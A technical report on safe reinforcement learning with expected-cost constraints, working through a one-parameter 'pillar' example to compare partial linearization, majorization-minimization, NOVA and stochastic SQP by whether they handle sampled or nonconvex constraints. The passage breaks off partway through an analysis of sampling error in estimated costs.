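# Safe reinforcement learning with expected-cost constraints: local convex approximations and the constraints they can handle

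## What an expected-cost constraint is, and when it is convex or deterministic

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to avoid some kind of harm. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial robot arm that, while learning to assemble a new product, could damage itself or the plant, or injure people working nearby. A common way to express this requirement is to assign a numerical cost to harmful events and require the average total cost to stay below a limit.

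That problem is usually too hard to solve directly for agents of realistic size. Many methods therefore solve an easier problem at each update, replacing the true reward and the true cost each with a linear or quadratic function. These functions, called surrogates, only have to be accurate near the agent's current behaviour. In *Convergent Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2019) wrote that earlier methods of this type can handle some constraints but not others, and they proposed one that handles more. Judging that claim requires knowing what kinds of constraint there are.

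### The constrained decision problem

The usual model of an agent acting step by step is the Markov decision process (MDP). At step t the agent is in a state sₜ, takes an action aₜ and receives a reward r(sₜ, aₜ). The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability of each available action in every state. Except in the smallest problems, the policy is a function with a vector θ of adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and learning means changing θ.

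A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less by multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away has about 35% of the weight of an immediate one. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues also allow γ = 1 in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, but only in tasks where every run ends.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has a cost d(sₜ, aₜ) alongside the reward. In the notation of Yu and colleagues, the problem is to

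minimise J(θ) = E[ −Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to D(θ) = E[ Σ γᵗ d(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ D0.

J has a minus sign because optimisation problems are usually written as minimisation, so a low J means a high reward. E is the average over the runs the policy might produce, which vary because the starting state, the actions and the transitions are random. A policy is feasible if its expected cost D(θ) is no higher than the limit D0. Problems with several costs have a limit for each, but this changes the theory little, so this section uses a single cost.

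Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) note in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that researchers often model safe reinforcement learning this way. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the approach's popularity to the similarity between the cost and the reward, which are both discounted sums and can therefore be estimated by the same methods.

The constraint limits the average cost, so the cost of a single run may be far above D0. It also doesn't specify which policies must obey it, so two methods can both claim to "satisfy the constraint" and mean quite different things. Achiam and colleagues want every policy that the agent tries during training to come close to satisfying the limit. Yu and colleagues say that their algorithm does not guarantee safe exploration during training, and their theorem is about the point to which the policies converge.

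### An example with one parameter

Suppose an agent has to get past a pillar. It makes two choices in succession, each of them "left" or "right". If the choices agree, it passes on that side. If they differ, it walks into the pillar, at a cost of 1. The two choices are independent, and each is "left" with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)),

where θ is now a single number. A large positive θ makes the agent go left nearly always, and a large negative θ makes it go right nearly always. The run ends after two choices, so γ = 1 is harmless.

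A collision takes one "left" and one "right", in either order, which gives

D(θ) = 2p(1 − p).

This is highest at θ = 0, where p = 0.5 and the agent collides half the time, and it falls towards zero on both sides. (An agent that remembered its first choice could simply repeat it and never collide. This one cannot, and real policies too are often limited in what they can express.)

If the limit is D0 = 0.32, the condition 2p(1 − p) ≤ 0.32 holds when p ≤ 0.2 or p ≥ 0.8, that is, when θ ≤ −1.386 or θ ≥ 1.386. The allowed policies form two separate pieces, one for agents that mostly go right and one for agents that mostly go left. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The line from −1.386 to 1.386 passes through θ = 0, where the expected cost of 0.5 exceeds the limit, so the set is not convex.

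If the reward favours going right, J decreases as p decreases, so the best policies are in the left-hand piece of the θ line, at large negative values. An agent that starts in the other piece is safe but on the wrong side of the pillar, and it can't move gradually to the better side without passing through policies that collide too often.

### Gradients, distances and stationary points

Methods that improve θ in small steps need to know how J and D change when θ changes. At first sight this looks awkward, because a change in θ alters both the actions and the states that the agent goes on to visit. The policy gradient theorem removes the difficulty. For the cost it can be written as

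∇D(θ) = E[ Σ γᵗ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) · Q(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where Q(s, a) is the expected cumulative cost of taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The same formula with rewards in place of costs, and a minus sign, gives ∇J. As Sutton and colleagues stress, the right-hand side contains no derivative of the distribution of states. Runs of the current policy are therefore enough to estimate the gradient, and nobody needs a model of the environment.

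In the pillar example, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to θ is 1 − p for a "left" and −p for a "right". A run that ends in a collision has one of each and a cost of 1, so it contributes 1 − 2p. A run without a collision contributes 0 because its cost is 0. Collisions happen with probability 2p(1 − p), so the average contribution is 2p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is the derivative of D with respect to θ. At p = 0.2 this derivative is 0.192, while any single run gives either 0.6 or 0.

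A small change in θ can alter behaviour a great deal in one region and hardly at all in another, so some methods measure the size of a step by the change in action probabilities instead. They usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy π and an old policy π′ in a given state, it is the sum over actions of π(a) log[π(a)/π′(a)], which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. Achiam and colleagues average the divergence over the states that the old policy visits and keep that average below a small number δ. The policies that meet this limit form the trust region. In the pillar example, moving from p = 0.8 to p = 0.85 gives a divergence of about 0.008. Jumping from p = 0.8 to p = 0.2, from one edge of the gap to the other, gives 0.83, about a hundred times as much, so a method with a tight trust region will not make that jump.

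Such methods can, in general, be expected to reach only a stationary point, which is a feasible point from which no small allowed move improves the objective to first order. When the allowed set X is convex, this condition has a compact form. Sun, Babu and Palomar (2017), in *Majorization-Minimization Algorithms in Signal Processing, Communications, and Machine Learning*, call x stationary for a function f if ∇f(x)ᵀ(y − x) ≥ 0 for every y in X, meaning that f does not initially fall in the direction of any other allowed point.

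With a nonconvex set that test is too strict, because the straight path to y may leave the set at once. At θ = 1.386 in the pillar example, the constraint allows small moves only to larger θ, which make the agent go left even more often and so raise J. The point is therefore stationary. It would fail the test for convex sets, since θ = −2 is allowed and lies downhill, but no sequence of small allowed steps leads there. A method that provably converges to a stationary point may therefore still settle at θ = 1.386, with the agent on the wrong side of the pillar and θ at the boundary of the allowed set.

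Many of the convergence results also need the Slater condition, which here means that some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare, so that D ≤ D0 − ξ for some margin ξ > 0. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, consider this mild in practice, because people usually know at least one policy that is well within the limit. They also use the margin to bound the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, which is roughly the reward that the best policy loses for each unit by which the limit tightens. The bound is the reward gap between the best policy and the policy with margin ξ, divided by ξ, so the multiplier may become very large when the margin is tiny. The pillar problem meets the condition easily, since p = 0.1 gives D = 0.18, a margin of 0.14. Yu and colleagues instead require a point that strictly satisfies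 the surrogate constraint in the limit of their algorithm.

### Exact or sampled, convex or not

How hard an expected-cost constraint is to approximate depends on whether D(θ) and its gradient can be computed exactly, and on the shape of the set of θ that the constraint allows. Liu, Lau and Kananian (2018), in *Stochastic Successive Convex Approximation for Non-Convex Constrained Stochastic Optimization*, treat these as separate challenges, noting that the constraint functions may be nonconvex and that the expectations inside them may be difficult to calculate accurately.

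A constraint is deterministic here if the person solving the problem can compute its value and gradient exactly at any point, even if the environment is random. The pillar agent acts at random, but D = 2p(1 − p) is an ordinary formula, so the constraint is deterministic for anyone who has the formula. The same constraint is stochastic for someone who can only watch the agent walk, because they see a 0 or a 1 each time and have to estimate D by averaging.

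Yu and colleagues give a more serious example, the linear-quadratic regulator, which is a standard problem in control theory. The state x moves according to a linear equation, the controller applies a force −Fx, and the costs are quadratic. The matrix F corresponds to θ. If the only randomness is in the starting state x₀, the expected cost is E[x₀ᵀPx₀], where the matrix P solves an equation built from F and the known dynamics. There is still a closed form if Gaussian noise also disturbs the motion. If the noise has a more complicated or unknown distribution, there is no closed form, and D can only be evaluated by sampling.

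Besides being noisy, the samples come from the agent's current policy. To check whether another policy is feasible before running it, one has to estimate its cost from the current policy's data. Achiam and colleagues describe this off-policy evaluation as a known difficulty. This is one reason local surrogates are attractive, since they need only the value and gradient at the current θ.

A convex function always gives a convex allowed set, but a nonconvex function can give one too. In a modified pillar problem where each "left" costs 1, whatever the other choice, and the limit is 0.4, the constraint D = 2p ≤ 0.4 means p ≤ 0.2, or θ ≤ −1.386. The allowed set is a half-line, which is convex, although 2p plotted against θ is an S-shaped curve, which is not. Authors use "nonconvex constraint" for both a nonconvex function and a nonconvex allowed set. In this report, it refers to the allowed set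 unless otherwise stated.

The set is not convex in θ for most policies of practical interest. Yu and colleagues state that J and D are both nonconvex in θ when the policy is a parametrised function rather than a table of actions. In the regulator problem, D is nonconvex in F even though all the cost matrices are positive definite. Ding and colleagues find a nonconvex constraint set even for softmax policies in which every state-action pair has its own parameter. This nonconvexity depends on describing the policy by θ. For small CMDPs, a classical linear program instead uses how often the policy visits each state and action as its variables, and the constraint is linear in those variables.

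The two properties vary independently, which leaves four cases:

| | Allowed set convex in θ | Allowed set not convex in θ |
|---|---|---|
| **D computed exactly** | | |
| **D estimated from samples** | | |

The original pillar problem belongs in the right-hand column, in the upper cell if you have the formula and in the lower cell if you have only runs. The variant with a charge for every "left" belongs in the left-hand column. A deep reinforcement learning agent with a cost limit will nearly always be in the bottom right, because nobody has a formula for the cost of a neural network's behaviour and there is no reason to expect a convex set. The cells are empty because the question is which methods can go in each, and with what guarantee.

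In this literature, a "stochastic constraint" is a limit on an expectation that has to be estimated from samples, not a limit on the probability of something bad. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) divides cumulative constraints into those that limit the expected cost and those that limit the probability of the total cost exceeding a threshold. Liu and colleagues observe that a probability limit is not exactly an instance of their problem, although a smooth approximation can turn it into one. In the pillar example, the average cost equals the probability of a collision because the cost is always 0 or 1. When costs vary in size, the two kinds of limit are not equivalent, although *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a well-chosen cost can make an expected-cost limit imply a probability limit.

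### What Yu and colleagues claimed in 2019

Yu and colleagues make the remark in their third section, just before they introduce their own algorithm. They consider replacing J and D with surrogates that have convenient properties, and mention two ways to do this. One is to build local quadratic approximations that are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere and so have a single lowest point. For this they cite *Decomposition by Partial Linearization* by Scutari, Facchinei and colleagues (2013), which is about how users can share a wireless network while limiting interference. The other is to use surrogates that never fall below the original function, for which they cite the overview by Sun and colleagues, published online in 2016 and in print in 2017.

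They object that the approximate problem may have no feasible point even when the original problem has one, and that "these methods only deal with deterministic and/or convex constraints."

"These methods" refers to the two surrogate schemes just named, and neither source is about reinforcement learning. The sentence is not a criticism of safe reinforcement learning as a whole, or of Achiam and colleagues' Constrained Policy Optimization, which two years earlier had already applied local surrogates to cost constraints estimated from samples, with neural-network policies. Yu and colleagues discuss that algorithm elsewhere, among methods based on Lagrange multipliers. They criticize that group for a different reason, which is that some of its methods have no convergence guarantee and others converge to points that may not be stationary for the CMDP.

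The "and/or" is harder to interpret. If it means "and", the two schemes can handle only constraints that are both deterministic and convex, the top left cell of the grid. If it means "or", they can handle every cell except the bottom right, where the constraint is both stochastic and nonconvex. The second reading fits the context better, since Yu and colleagues go on to say that their own method handles stochastic and nonconvex constraints. It also fits the paper that inspired their algorithm, in which Liu and colleagues wrote a year earlier that most existing algorithms for nonconvex stochastic optimisation consider only "deterministic and convex constraints". They used "and" rather than "and/or", but limited the claim to most algorithms. On the same page, they credit an earlier upper-bound method with finding stationary points under deterministic, nonconvex constraints. So if the 2019 sentence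 were about upper-bound methods in general, that method would already have been a counterexample to the stricter reading.

The following sections test the claim cell by cell, starting with the two schemes in the claim and the case that favours them most, where the constraint can be computed exactly.

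## Quadratic and upper-bound surrogates when the constraint is known exactly

When D(θ) has a known formula, there is no sampling noise, and the only remaining difficulty is the shape of the allowed set. Both schemes in Yu and colleagues' remark come from this setting. In the two papers they cite for these schemes, a surrogate replaces only the objective. A year after the first paper, some of the same researchers extended the idea to the constraint. Their method can handle nonconvex constraints if it starts from a feasible point and the user can bound the constraint's curvature.

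### Partial linearization

In the 2013 method of Scutari and colleagues, each user i of a wireless network chooses a vector xᵢ, such as its transmit power on each channel, from a set Kᵢ of allowed choices. The goal is to minimise a sum U(x) = Σ fⱼ(x), where each fⱼ can depend on every user's choices and may be nonconvex.

1. For each user, keep every fⱼ that is convex in that user's own variables when the other users' choices stay fixed.
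2. Replace every other fⱼ by its tangent at xⁿ.
3. Add a quadratic term (τ/2)‖xᵢ − xᵢⁿ‖², which makes the surrogate strongly convex, and find the point x̂ᵢ in Kᵢ where the surrogate is lowest.
4. Move part of the way there: xⁿ⁺¹ = xⁿ + γ(x̂ − xⁿ), with a step size γ between 0 and 1.

The tangents in step 2 penalize each user for the harm that a change in its transmission would do to the others.

The surrogate may dip below U away from xⁿ, so a low surrogate value at x̂ doesn't prove that U is low there. What the method relies on is that the surrogate and U have the same gradient at xⁿ. If the surrogate curves upwards by at least c everywhere, it follows that

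∇U(xⁿ)ᵀ(x̂ − xⁿ) ≤ −c‖x̂ − xⁿ‖².

So the true objective initially decreases along the line from xⁿ to x̂, unless x̂ = xⁿ, in which case xⁿ is already stationary. A full step might overshoot, so step 4 uses a step size γ. If L bounds how fast the gradient of U changes, a constant γ works as long as 2c ≥ γL. If L is unknown, γ can shrink towards zero, slowly enough that the step sizes still add up to infinity. Under either rule, Scutari and colleagues prove that every limit point (a point the sequence keeps returning arbitrarily close to) is stationary.

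Keeping the convex parts makes the method faster. In simulated networks with 64 subcarriers, averaged over 100 random sets of channels, it was almost three orders of magnitude faster than a gradient method that linearised everything and used the same tuning. Tuning the gradient method separately cut the gap to about one order of magnitude. A CMDP with a neural-network policy is unlikely to benefit, because J usually has no part known to be convex in θ. Scutari and colleagues note that their method reduces to a gradient-like one when there is no convexity to keep.

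The method requires each Kᵢ to be closed and convex. In the main example, Kᵢ is defined by linear power limits with known coefficients. Step 3 minimises over Kᵢ itself rather than a surrogate, so the user must know the set and be able to optimise over it. Step 4 also needs convexity, because the new point lies on the line segment between xⁿ and x̂, and that segment could leave a nonconvex set.

The variant of the pillar problem in which every "left" costs 1 meets these assumptions, since its allowed set is the half-line θ ≤ −1.386. Suppose the reward favours going left, with J = −2p. With τ = 0.2, full steps and a start at θ = −3, the method moves to −2.55 and then to −1.88. The next surrogate has its minimum at −0.72, outside the allowed set, so the method stops at the boundary, −1.386, which is the best allowed policy. In the original pillar problem the allowed set has two pieces, so the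 problem doesn't meet the assumptions and the theorem doesn't apply.

Scutari and colleagues add that their method can be made robust to random errors in the prices, which are gradients of the objective, if its step sizes shrink. They don't address errors in the constraint, because the method never estimates it.

### Majorization-minimization

Majorization-minimization (MM) uses a surrogate u that touches the objective f at the current point xₜ and lies on or above it everywhere else in the allowed set X. The next point xₜ₊₁ is wherever u is lowest in X. This can't make the objective worse, because

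f(xₜ₊₁) ≤ u(xₜ₊₁) ≤ u(xₜ) = f(xₜ).

The first inequality holds because u lies above f, the second because xₜ₊₁ minimises u, and the equality because the two functions touch at xₜ. The method needs no step size, and the argument does not require u to be convex.

Successive convex approximation (SCA), the family to which partial linearization belongs, has different requirements. Palomar (2020), in *Algorithms*, a set of lecture slides, puts the two side by side: MM needs an upper bound that may be nonconvex, while SCA needs a strongly convex surrogate that may fall below the function. The difference is easy to see for the quadratic surrogate

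f(y) + ∇f(y)ᵀ(x − y) + (τ/2)‖x − y‖².

If L again bounds how fast the gradient changes, this surrogate is guaranteed to be an upper bound when τ ≥ L. Partial linearization needs only τ ≥ L/2 with full steps, and it can use an even smaller τ with smaller steps. A large τ makes the steps short, and Sun and colleagues attribute MM's sometimes slow convergence mainly to the upper-bound condition.

The names don't always follow this division. Scutari and Sun (2018), in *Parallel and Distributed Successive Convex Approximation Methods for Big-Data Optimization*, present MM as one instance of SCA. *A Framework for Fractional Matrix Programming Problems with Applications in FBL MU-MIMO* (2025) uses "MM" for a scheme that also replaces nonconvex constraint functions with surrogates. The name "MM" is therefore not enough to determine which constraints a method can handle.

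In the overview by Sun and colleagues, which Yu and colleagues cite, MM does not change the constraint. The allowed set must be nonempty and closed but need not be convex, and the descent argument above works for any such set. The proof that the sequence approaches stationary points does assume a convex set. For nonconvex sets, Sun and colleagues give no general theorem and say that convergence "deserves a case by case study".

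Palomar gives an example of such a case, the design of signals with low autocorrelation (similarity to delayed copies of themselves). The signal is a list of complex numbers that must all have absolute value 1. The unit circle isn't convex, but with a suitable surrogate each subproblem amounts to finding the point on the circle nearest to a given complex number. The solution keeps the number's angle and sets its absolute value to 1, so the subproblem is easy to solve even though the constraint is nonconvex.

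The same is true of the pillar problem when the constraint's formula is known. Suppose the reward favours going right, so the agent minimises J = 2p, the expected number of "left" choices. The curvature of J never exceeds 0.193, so a quadratic surrogate with τ = 0.2 is an upper bound. The agent starts at θ = 2, where it usually goes left. The surrogate is lowest at 0.95, inside the forbidden gap, so the first update moves θ to the nearest allowed point, the gap's edge at 1.386. The new surrogate is lowest at −0.21, and the nearest allowed point is now −1.386, on the far side. The second update therefore crosses the gap, and J drops from 1.6 to 0.4.

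So an upper-bound surrogate for the objective doesn't by itself trap the agent on the wrong side of the pillar. The agent can jump to the other side because solving the subproblem means searching the whole allowed set, including a piece the agent has never visited. That search is easy with one parameter and a formula, but with a neural network, finding the best point in an irregular set of weights is about as hard as the original problem.

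### NOVA: a convex approximation inside the allowed set

Scutari, Facchinei and colleagues (2014), in *Parallel and Distributed Methods for Nonconvex Optimization*, consider problems of the form

minimise U(x) subject to gⱼ(x) ≤ 0 for every j, with x in K,

where K is closed and convex but U and the gⱼ may be nonconvex. A CMDP has this form if g(θ) = D(θ) − D0. Their algorithm, NOVA (for "inner convex approximation"), treats the objective as SCA does, with a strongly convex surrogate that has the right gradient at the current point y and need not be an upper bound. The constraint gets a surrogate g̃(x; y) that has to meet stricter conditions:

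- it is convex in x;
- at x = y it has the same value and the same gradient as g;
- it is at least as large as g at every x in K.

The last of these is the upper-bound condition of MM, now applied to the constraint. If g has no useful structure, but L bounds how fast its gradient changes, one surrogate that meets all three is

g̃(x; y) = g(y) + ∇g(y)ᵀ(x − y) + (L/2)‖x − y‖².

NOVA finds the point x̂ that minimises the objective's surrogate subject to g̃ ≤ 0, then moves from y a fraction γ of the way to x̂.

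Every point that NOVA visits is feasible. Suppose that y is feasible. Since g̃ equals g at y, we have g̃(y; y) ≤ 0, so y is also feasible for its own subproblem. Any x with g̃(x; y) ≤ 0 also has g(x) ≤ 0, because g̃ is never below g. The subproblem's feasible set is convex, contains y, and lies inside the true feasible set. The next point is on the line segment between y and x̂, which are both in this convex set, so it is in the set too. The same argument applies to every later update.

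For a CMDP, this would mean that every policy the agent runs during training satisfies the limit on expected cost. Scutari and colleagues want this property partly because some systems have to run while the algorithm is still working, so the interim settings must respect limits on power or interference. The guarantee covers the solutions of the subproblems, but not necessarily the intermediate iterates of the solver used to find them. For example, a solver that uses Lagrange multipliers will in general violate shared constraints before it converges. Scutari and colleagues describe a different solver for applications where such violations matter.

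The convergence theorem has much the same form as the one for partial linearization. With a constant step size small enough for the curvature of the objective, every limit point is a stationary point of the original nonconvex problem. With shrinking steps, at least one limit point is stationary, and every limit point is stationary if the allowed set is bounded and the surrogates meet some additional smoothness conditions. The theorem doesn't bound the number of updates. It requires a regularity condition at every feasible point. For a single constraint, away from the edge of K, this means that the gradient of g is nonzero where g = 0. The pillar problem satisfies this condition because the slope of D at the two edges of the gap is ±0.192.

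Earlier work had also used convex approximations of nonconvex constraints. According to the NOVA paper, one result assumed that the whole sequence of iterates converges, which is hard to show in general. Another required a strongly convex objective, and a third covered only differences of two convex functions. Scutari and colleagues believed theirs was the first attempt to extend successive convex approximation (SCA) to general smooth nonconvex objectives and constraints.

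### Where the bound and the starting point come from

The quadratic surrogate requires a value of L, but NOVA users can often do without one when g has more structure. If g is the difference g⁺ − g⁻ of two convex functions, keeping g⁺ and replacing −g⁻ with its tangent gives a convex upper bound, because a concave function never rises above its tangent. The product x₁x₂ also has this form, since it equals ½(x₁ + x₂)² − ½(x₁² + x₂²).

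Scutari, Facchinei and colleagues (2016), in the second part of *Parallel and Distributed Methods for Nonconvex Optimization*, apply this to a cellular network where the goal is to maximise the lowest weighted data rate among users. They introduce a variable R for the common level of service and require each user's rate to be at least that user's share of R. These constraints are nonconvex, but each rate is a known function of the transmitted signals and can be written as one concave function minus another. They keep the first and linearise the second, so they don't need to estimate L. Feasible starting points are also easy to find, because when R = 0 the constraints require only nonnegative rates, which every allowed setting provides. They also prove that the regularity condition holds for this problem rather than assuming it.

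In reinforcement learning, the expected cost of a neural-network policy has no known decomposition of this kind. That leaves the quadratic surrogate, whose L must hold for every θ in K. Scutari and colleagues warn that users may have to estimate such constants, and that a loose estimate can slow the algorithm down. An estimate that is too low is worse, because the surrogate may no longer be an upper bound, in which case the feasibility proof fails.

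Needing a feasible starting policy is less of an obstacle in some applications. Ding and colleagues remark that people usually know a policy that stays well within the limit, and this applies here too. A robot arm, for instance, might begin by hardly moving. But a network with random initial weights may well violate the limit.

### NOVA on the pillar problem

The pillar problem shows why both requirements matter. If s = p(1 − p), then D = 2s, and the second derivative of D with respect to θ is 2s − 12s². It is largest in magnitude at θ = 0, where it equals −0.25, so L = 0.25.

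Take an infeasible start first. At θ = 1 the agent collides too often, with D ≈ 0.393, and the slope of D is about −0.182. The surrogate is

0.393 − 0.182(θ − 1) + 0.125(θ − 1)²,

and its minimum, at θ ≈ 1.73, is about 0.327. No θ brings it down to the limit of 0.32, so the subproblem is infeasible, although the true constraint holds for every θ above 1.386. This is what Yu and colleagues complained of.

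A tighter upper bound would solve the problem here. L limits how fast the slope can change in either direction, but an upper bound only has to account for upward curvature, and the second derivative of D never exceeds 1/12, or about 0.083. Replacing 0.25 with 1/12 lowers the surrogate's minimum to about 0.195, and the subproblem then allows every θ from 1.45 to 4.91, all of which are safe. Writing the expected cost as a function of p instead of θ also helps, because 2p − 2p² is concave and its tangent is therefore an upper bound. At p = 0.731 (θ = 1), the tangent constraint allows every p from 0.81 to 1.

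Neither remedy works for every infeasible start. At θ = 0 the true cost is 0.5 and its slope is zero. A convex function with zero slope at a point has its minimum there, so any convex surrogate that matches D's value and slope at θ = 0 is at least 0.5 everywhere, and its subproblem is infeasible however tightly it bounds D. With the constant 1/12, the subproblem is also infeasible for every θ between about −0.68 and 0.68, and with the tangent in p it is infeasible for p between 0.4 and 0.6. This happens because D is nonconvex, and at a local maximum its slope doesn't indicate which direction lowers the cost. NOVA avoids the problem by requiring a feasible start. Later methods that allow infeasible starts add a repair step.

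Now start NOVA at θ = 2, where the agent is safe but usually goes left, while the reward again favours going right, with J = 2p. Let K be the interval from −5 to 5, so that a best policy exists. With L = 0.25, a gradient surrogate for J with τ = 0.2, and full steps, all the conditions of the theorem hold. The first updates are:

| Current θ | Expected cost D | Values of θ that the subproblem allows | Next θ |
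|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.210 | 1.504 to 3.775 | 1.504 |
| 1.504 | 0.297 | 1.393 to 3.130 | 1.393 |
| 1.393 | 0.319 | 1.386 to 2.936 | 1.386 |

Each update moves as far towards "right" as the surrogate permits, and the sequence converges to the edge of the gap at ln 4 ≈ 1.3863 without crossing it. J ends at 1.6, whereas the best policy in K, at θ = −5, has J ≈ 0.013. The theorem still holds because the edge is a stationary point, in fact a local minimum. From θ = −2, the same algorithm moves to −3.05 in one update and continues to −5, so the outcome depends on which side of the gap the agent starts.

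No other choice of L would let the agent cross the gap. D is at least 0.5 at θ = 0, so any valid surrogate is too, and the subproblem never allows θ = 0. Its allowed set is an interval containing the current point, so it can't reach the other side. The same limit applies in higher dimensions to every method that approximates the allowed set by a convex set inside it. A convex set is connected, so if it contains the current policy and lies inside the true allowed set, it must lie inside the connected piece that contains the current policy. This limit follows from how NOVA guarantees feasibility. The MM scheme that crossed the gap avoided it only by searching the true set.

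The choice of L still affects how the agent reaches the edge. With L = 2.5, ten times too large, the first update from θ = 2 goes only to 1.76 instead of 1.504. With L = 0.02, which is too small, it goes to 1.339, where the expected cost of 0.329 exceeds the limit.

### Which constraints each framework admits

The 2013 theorem on partial linearization assumes a closed convex set, and that set must be known exactly to run the algorithm. Yu and colleagues' phrase "deterministic and/or convex" is therefore correct for this source, even if it is read as "deterministic and convex".

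In MM as Sun and colleagues present it, the user also knows the constraint exactly, but the constraint doesn't have to be convex. The procedure can run on any closed set over which the surrogate can be minimised, and the general convergence theorems cover the convex sets. The remark is fair to MM only if "and/or" includes constraints that are deterministic but nonconvex.

NOVA handles deterministic constraints whether or not they are convex, with a proof of convergence to stationary points. It appeared five years before the 2019 paper, and its first author also led the work on partial linearization. NOVA is therefore a counterexample to the stricter reading, if the remark is about local convex approximation in general. The upper row of the grid now has entries in both cells:

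| | Allowed set convex in θ | Allowed set not convex in θ |
|---|---|---|
| **D computed exactly** | Partial linearization, MM and NOVA, all with convergence to stationary points | NOVA, from a feasible start and with a valid upper bound; MM in particular cases where the surrogate can be minimised over the true set |

The restriction to deterministic constraints is the harder one to remove. NOVA's feasibility proof uses the exact value of g at the current point and a surrogate that is never below g. An agent that has to estimate D from a limited number of runs will sometimes underestimate it, and the resulting surrogate can allow policies that break the limit.

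## What sampling noise does to an approximated constraint

An agent that learns from runs has to estimate both its reward and its cost. Errors in the reward estimate do less harm than errors in the cost estimate, because they only send one update in a poor direction, which later updates can correct. Both schemes in the 2019 remark by Yu and colleagues have stochastic versions, but only the objective is random in them.

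### Sampling the objective over a known convex set

Yang, Scutari and colleagues (2014), in *A Parallel Stochastic Approximation Method for Nonconvex Multi-Agent Optimization Problems*, extend partial linearization to objectives of the form U(x) = E[f(x, ξ)], where ξ is random and nobody can calculate the average. In their wireless examples, x is the users' transmit power and ξ is the state of the radio channels, which fluctuates. At update t the algorithm sees one draw ξᵗ and does the following:

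1. It updates a running average of gradients, gᵗ = (1 − ρ)gᵗ⁻¹ + ρ∇f(xᵗ, ξᵗ).
2. It builds a strongly convex surrogate with slope gᵗ at xᵗ, keeping convex parts of the sampled function where there are any, and finds the surrogate's lowest point x̂ in the allowed set X.
3. It moves part of the way, xᵗ⁺¹ = xᵗ + γ(x̂ − xᵗ).

Both ρ and γ shrink towards zero, slowly enough that each has an infinite sum but fast enough that their squares have a finite sum. The ratio γ/ρ must also go to zero. For example, ρ = t^(−0.6) and γ = t^(−0.9) meet these conditions. x then moves slowly compared with the rate at which the average takes in new samples, so gᵗ approaches the true gradient at the current point. If the sampled gradients are correct on average and have finite variance, every limit point is stationary with probability one under some smoothness conditions.

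Mairal (2013), in *Stochastic Majorization-Minimization Algorithms for Large-Scale Optimization*, does something similar for MM. Each update draws one data point and builds a surrogate gₙ that equals that data point's loss at the current θ and is never below it elsewhere. The algorithm then averages the surrogates, ḡₙ = (1 − wₙ)ḡₙ₋₁ + wₙgₙ, and minimizes ḡₙ over a convex set. With wₙ = 1/n, ḡₙ is the plain average of the surrogates. It is an upper bound on the average of the sampled losses, but not necessarily on the expected loss, so MM loses its guarantee that no update makes the objective worse. If the data and the allowed set are bounded and the losses are well behaved, the sample average converges uniformly to the expected loss, and Mairal proves that the limit points are stationary when a bounded set of parameters describes the surrogates.

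As in the exact versions, both methods search only the allowed set, which is convex, so every iterate satisfies the constraint however misleading the samples are. For example, suppose every "left" in the pillar problem costs 1, so that the allowed set is θ ≤ −1.386, and the algorithm is given this set. An unlucky batch of runs may raise θ, making "left" more likely, when the reward favours going right, but θ will never exceed −1.386.

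The word "stochastic" in the names of these methods therefore refers to the objective. Their constraints are deterministic and convex, which puts them in the top left cell of the grid of four cases. The remark by Yu and colleagues holds for the stochastic versions of the two schemes, even under its stricter reading.

### Nonconvex constraints with a sampled objective

Sequential quadratic programming (SQP) is an older family of methods that doesn't need a convex set. At each update it replaces the objective with a quadratic and the constraint with its tangent. Berahas, Curtis and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Quadratic Optimization for Nonlinear Equality Constrained Stochastic Optimization*, adapt it to problems where the objective is sampled and the constraint is c(x) = 0 for a known, possibly nonlinear c. The step d solves

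minimise ḡᵀd + ½dᵀHd subject to c(x) + Jd = 0,

where ḡ is a sampled gradient of the objective, H is a matrix that sets the surrogate's curvature, and J is the Jacobian, which contains the gradients of the constraints.

The tangent may lie below the true constraint function, so SQP doesn't keep its iterates feasible. Suppose the pillar agent had to collide with probability exactly 0.32. An update from θ = 1.5, where the slope of D is −0.189, would step to 1.385, where the tangent equals 0.32 but D is 0.3202. The algorithm chooses its step sizes using a merit function, τf(x) + ‖c(x)‖₁, which adds the constraint violation to a weighted objective. It reaches feasibility only in the limit.

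Noise in ḡ does limited damage here because it affects only one of the step's two parts. The part that reduces the constraint violation depends only on c and J, which are exact, while the part that moves along the tangent to the constraint depends on ḡ. According to *An objective-function-free algorithm for nonconvex stochastic optimization* (2026), the main advantage of SQP under noise is that a random gradient doesn't move the tangent plane. The step is also linear in ḡ, so if ḡ is correct on average, the step is too. Suitably shrinking step sizes are then enough for convergence in expectation, even if the variance of ḡ never falls, as long as τ settles at a suitable value.

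The analysis also requires the singular values of J to stay away from zero. For a single constraint, this means its gradient never gets close to zero. In the pillar problem, this condition fails at θ = 0, where D is at its maximum.

Berahas and colleagues explicitly exclude stochastic constraints, as does much of the work that follows them. *Complexity of an inexact stochastic SQP algorithm for equality constrained optimization* (2026) assumes deterministic equality constraints. *An objective-function-free algorithm* adds inequality constraints, which are needed to express a cost limit, but these are also deterministic.

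### Misjudging which policies are feasible

Now suppose the pillar agent has no formula for D and has to count collisions. At θ = 1.5 the true cost is D ≈ 0.2983, comfortably below the limit of 0.32. The agent runs 100 episodes and takes the fraction that end in a collision. The standard error of that fraction is

√(D(1 − D)/n) = √(0.2983 × 0.7017/100) ≈ 0.0458.

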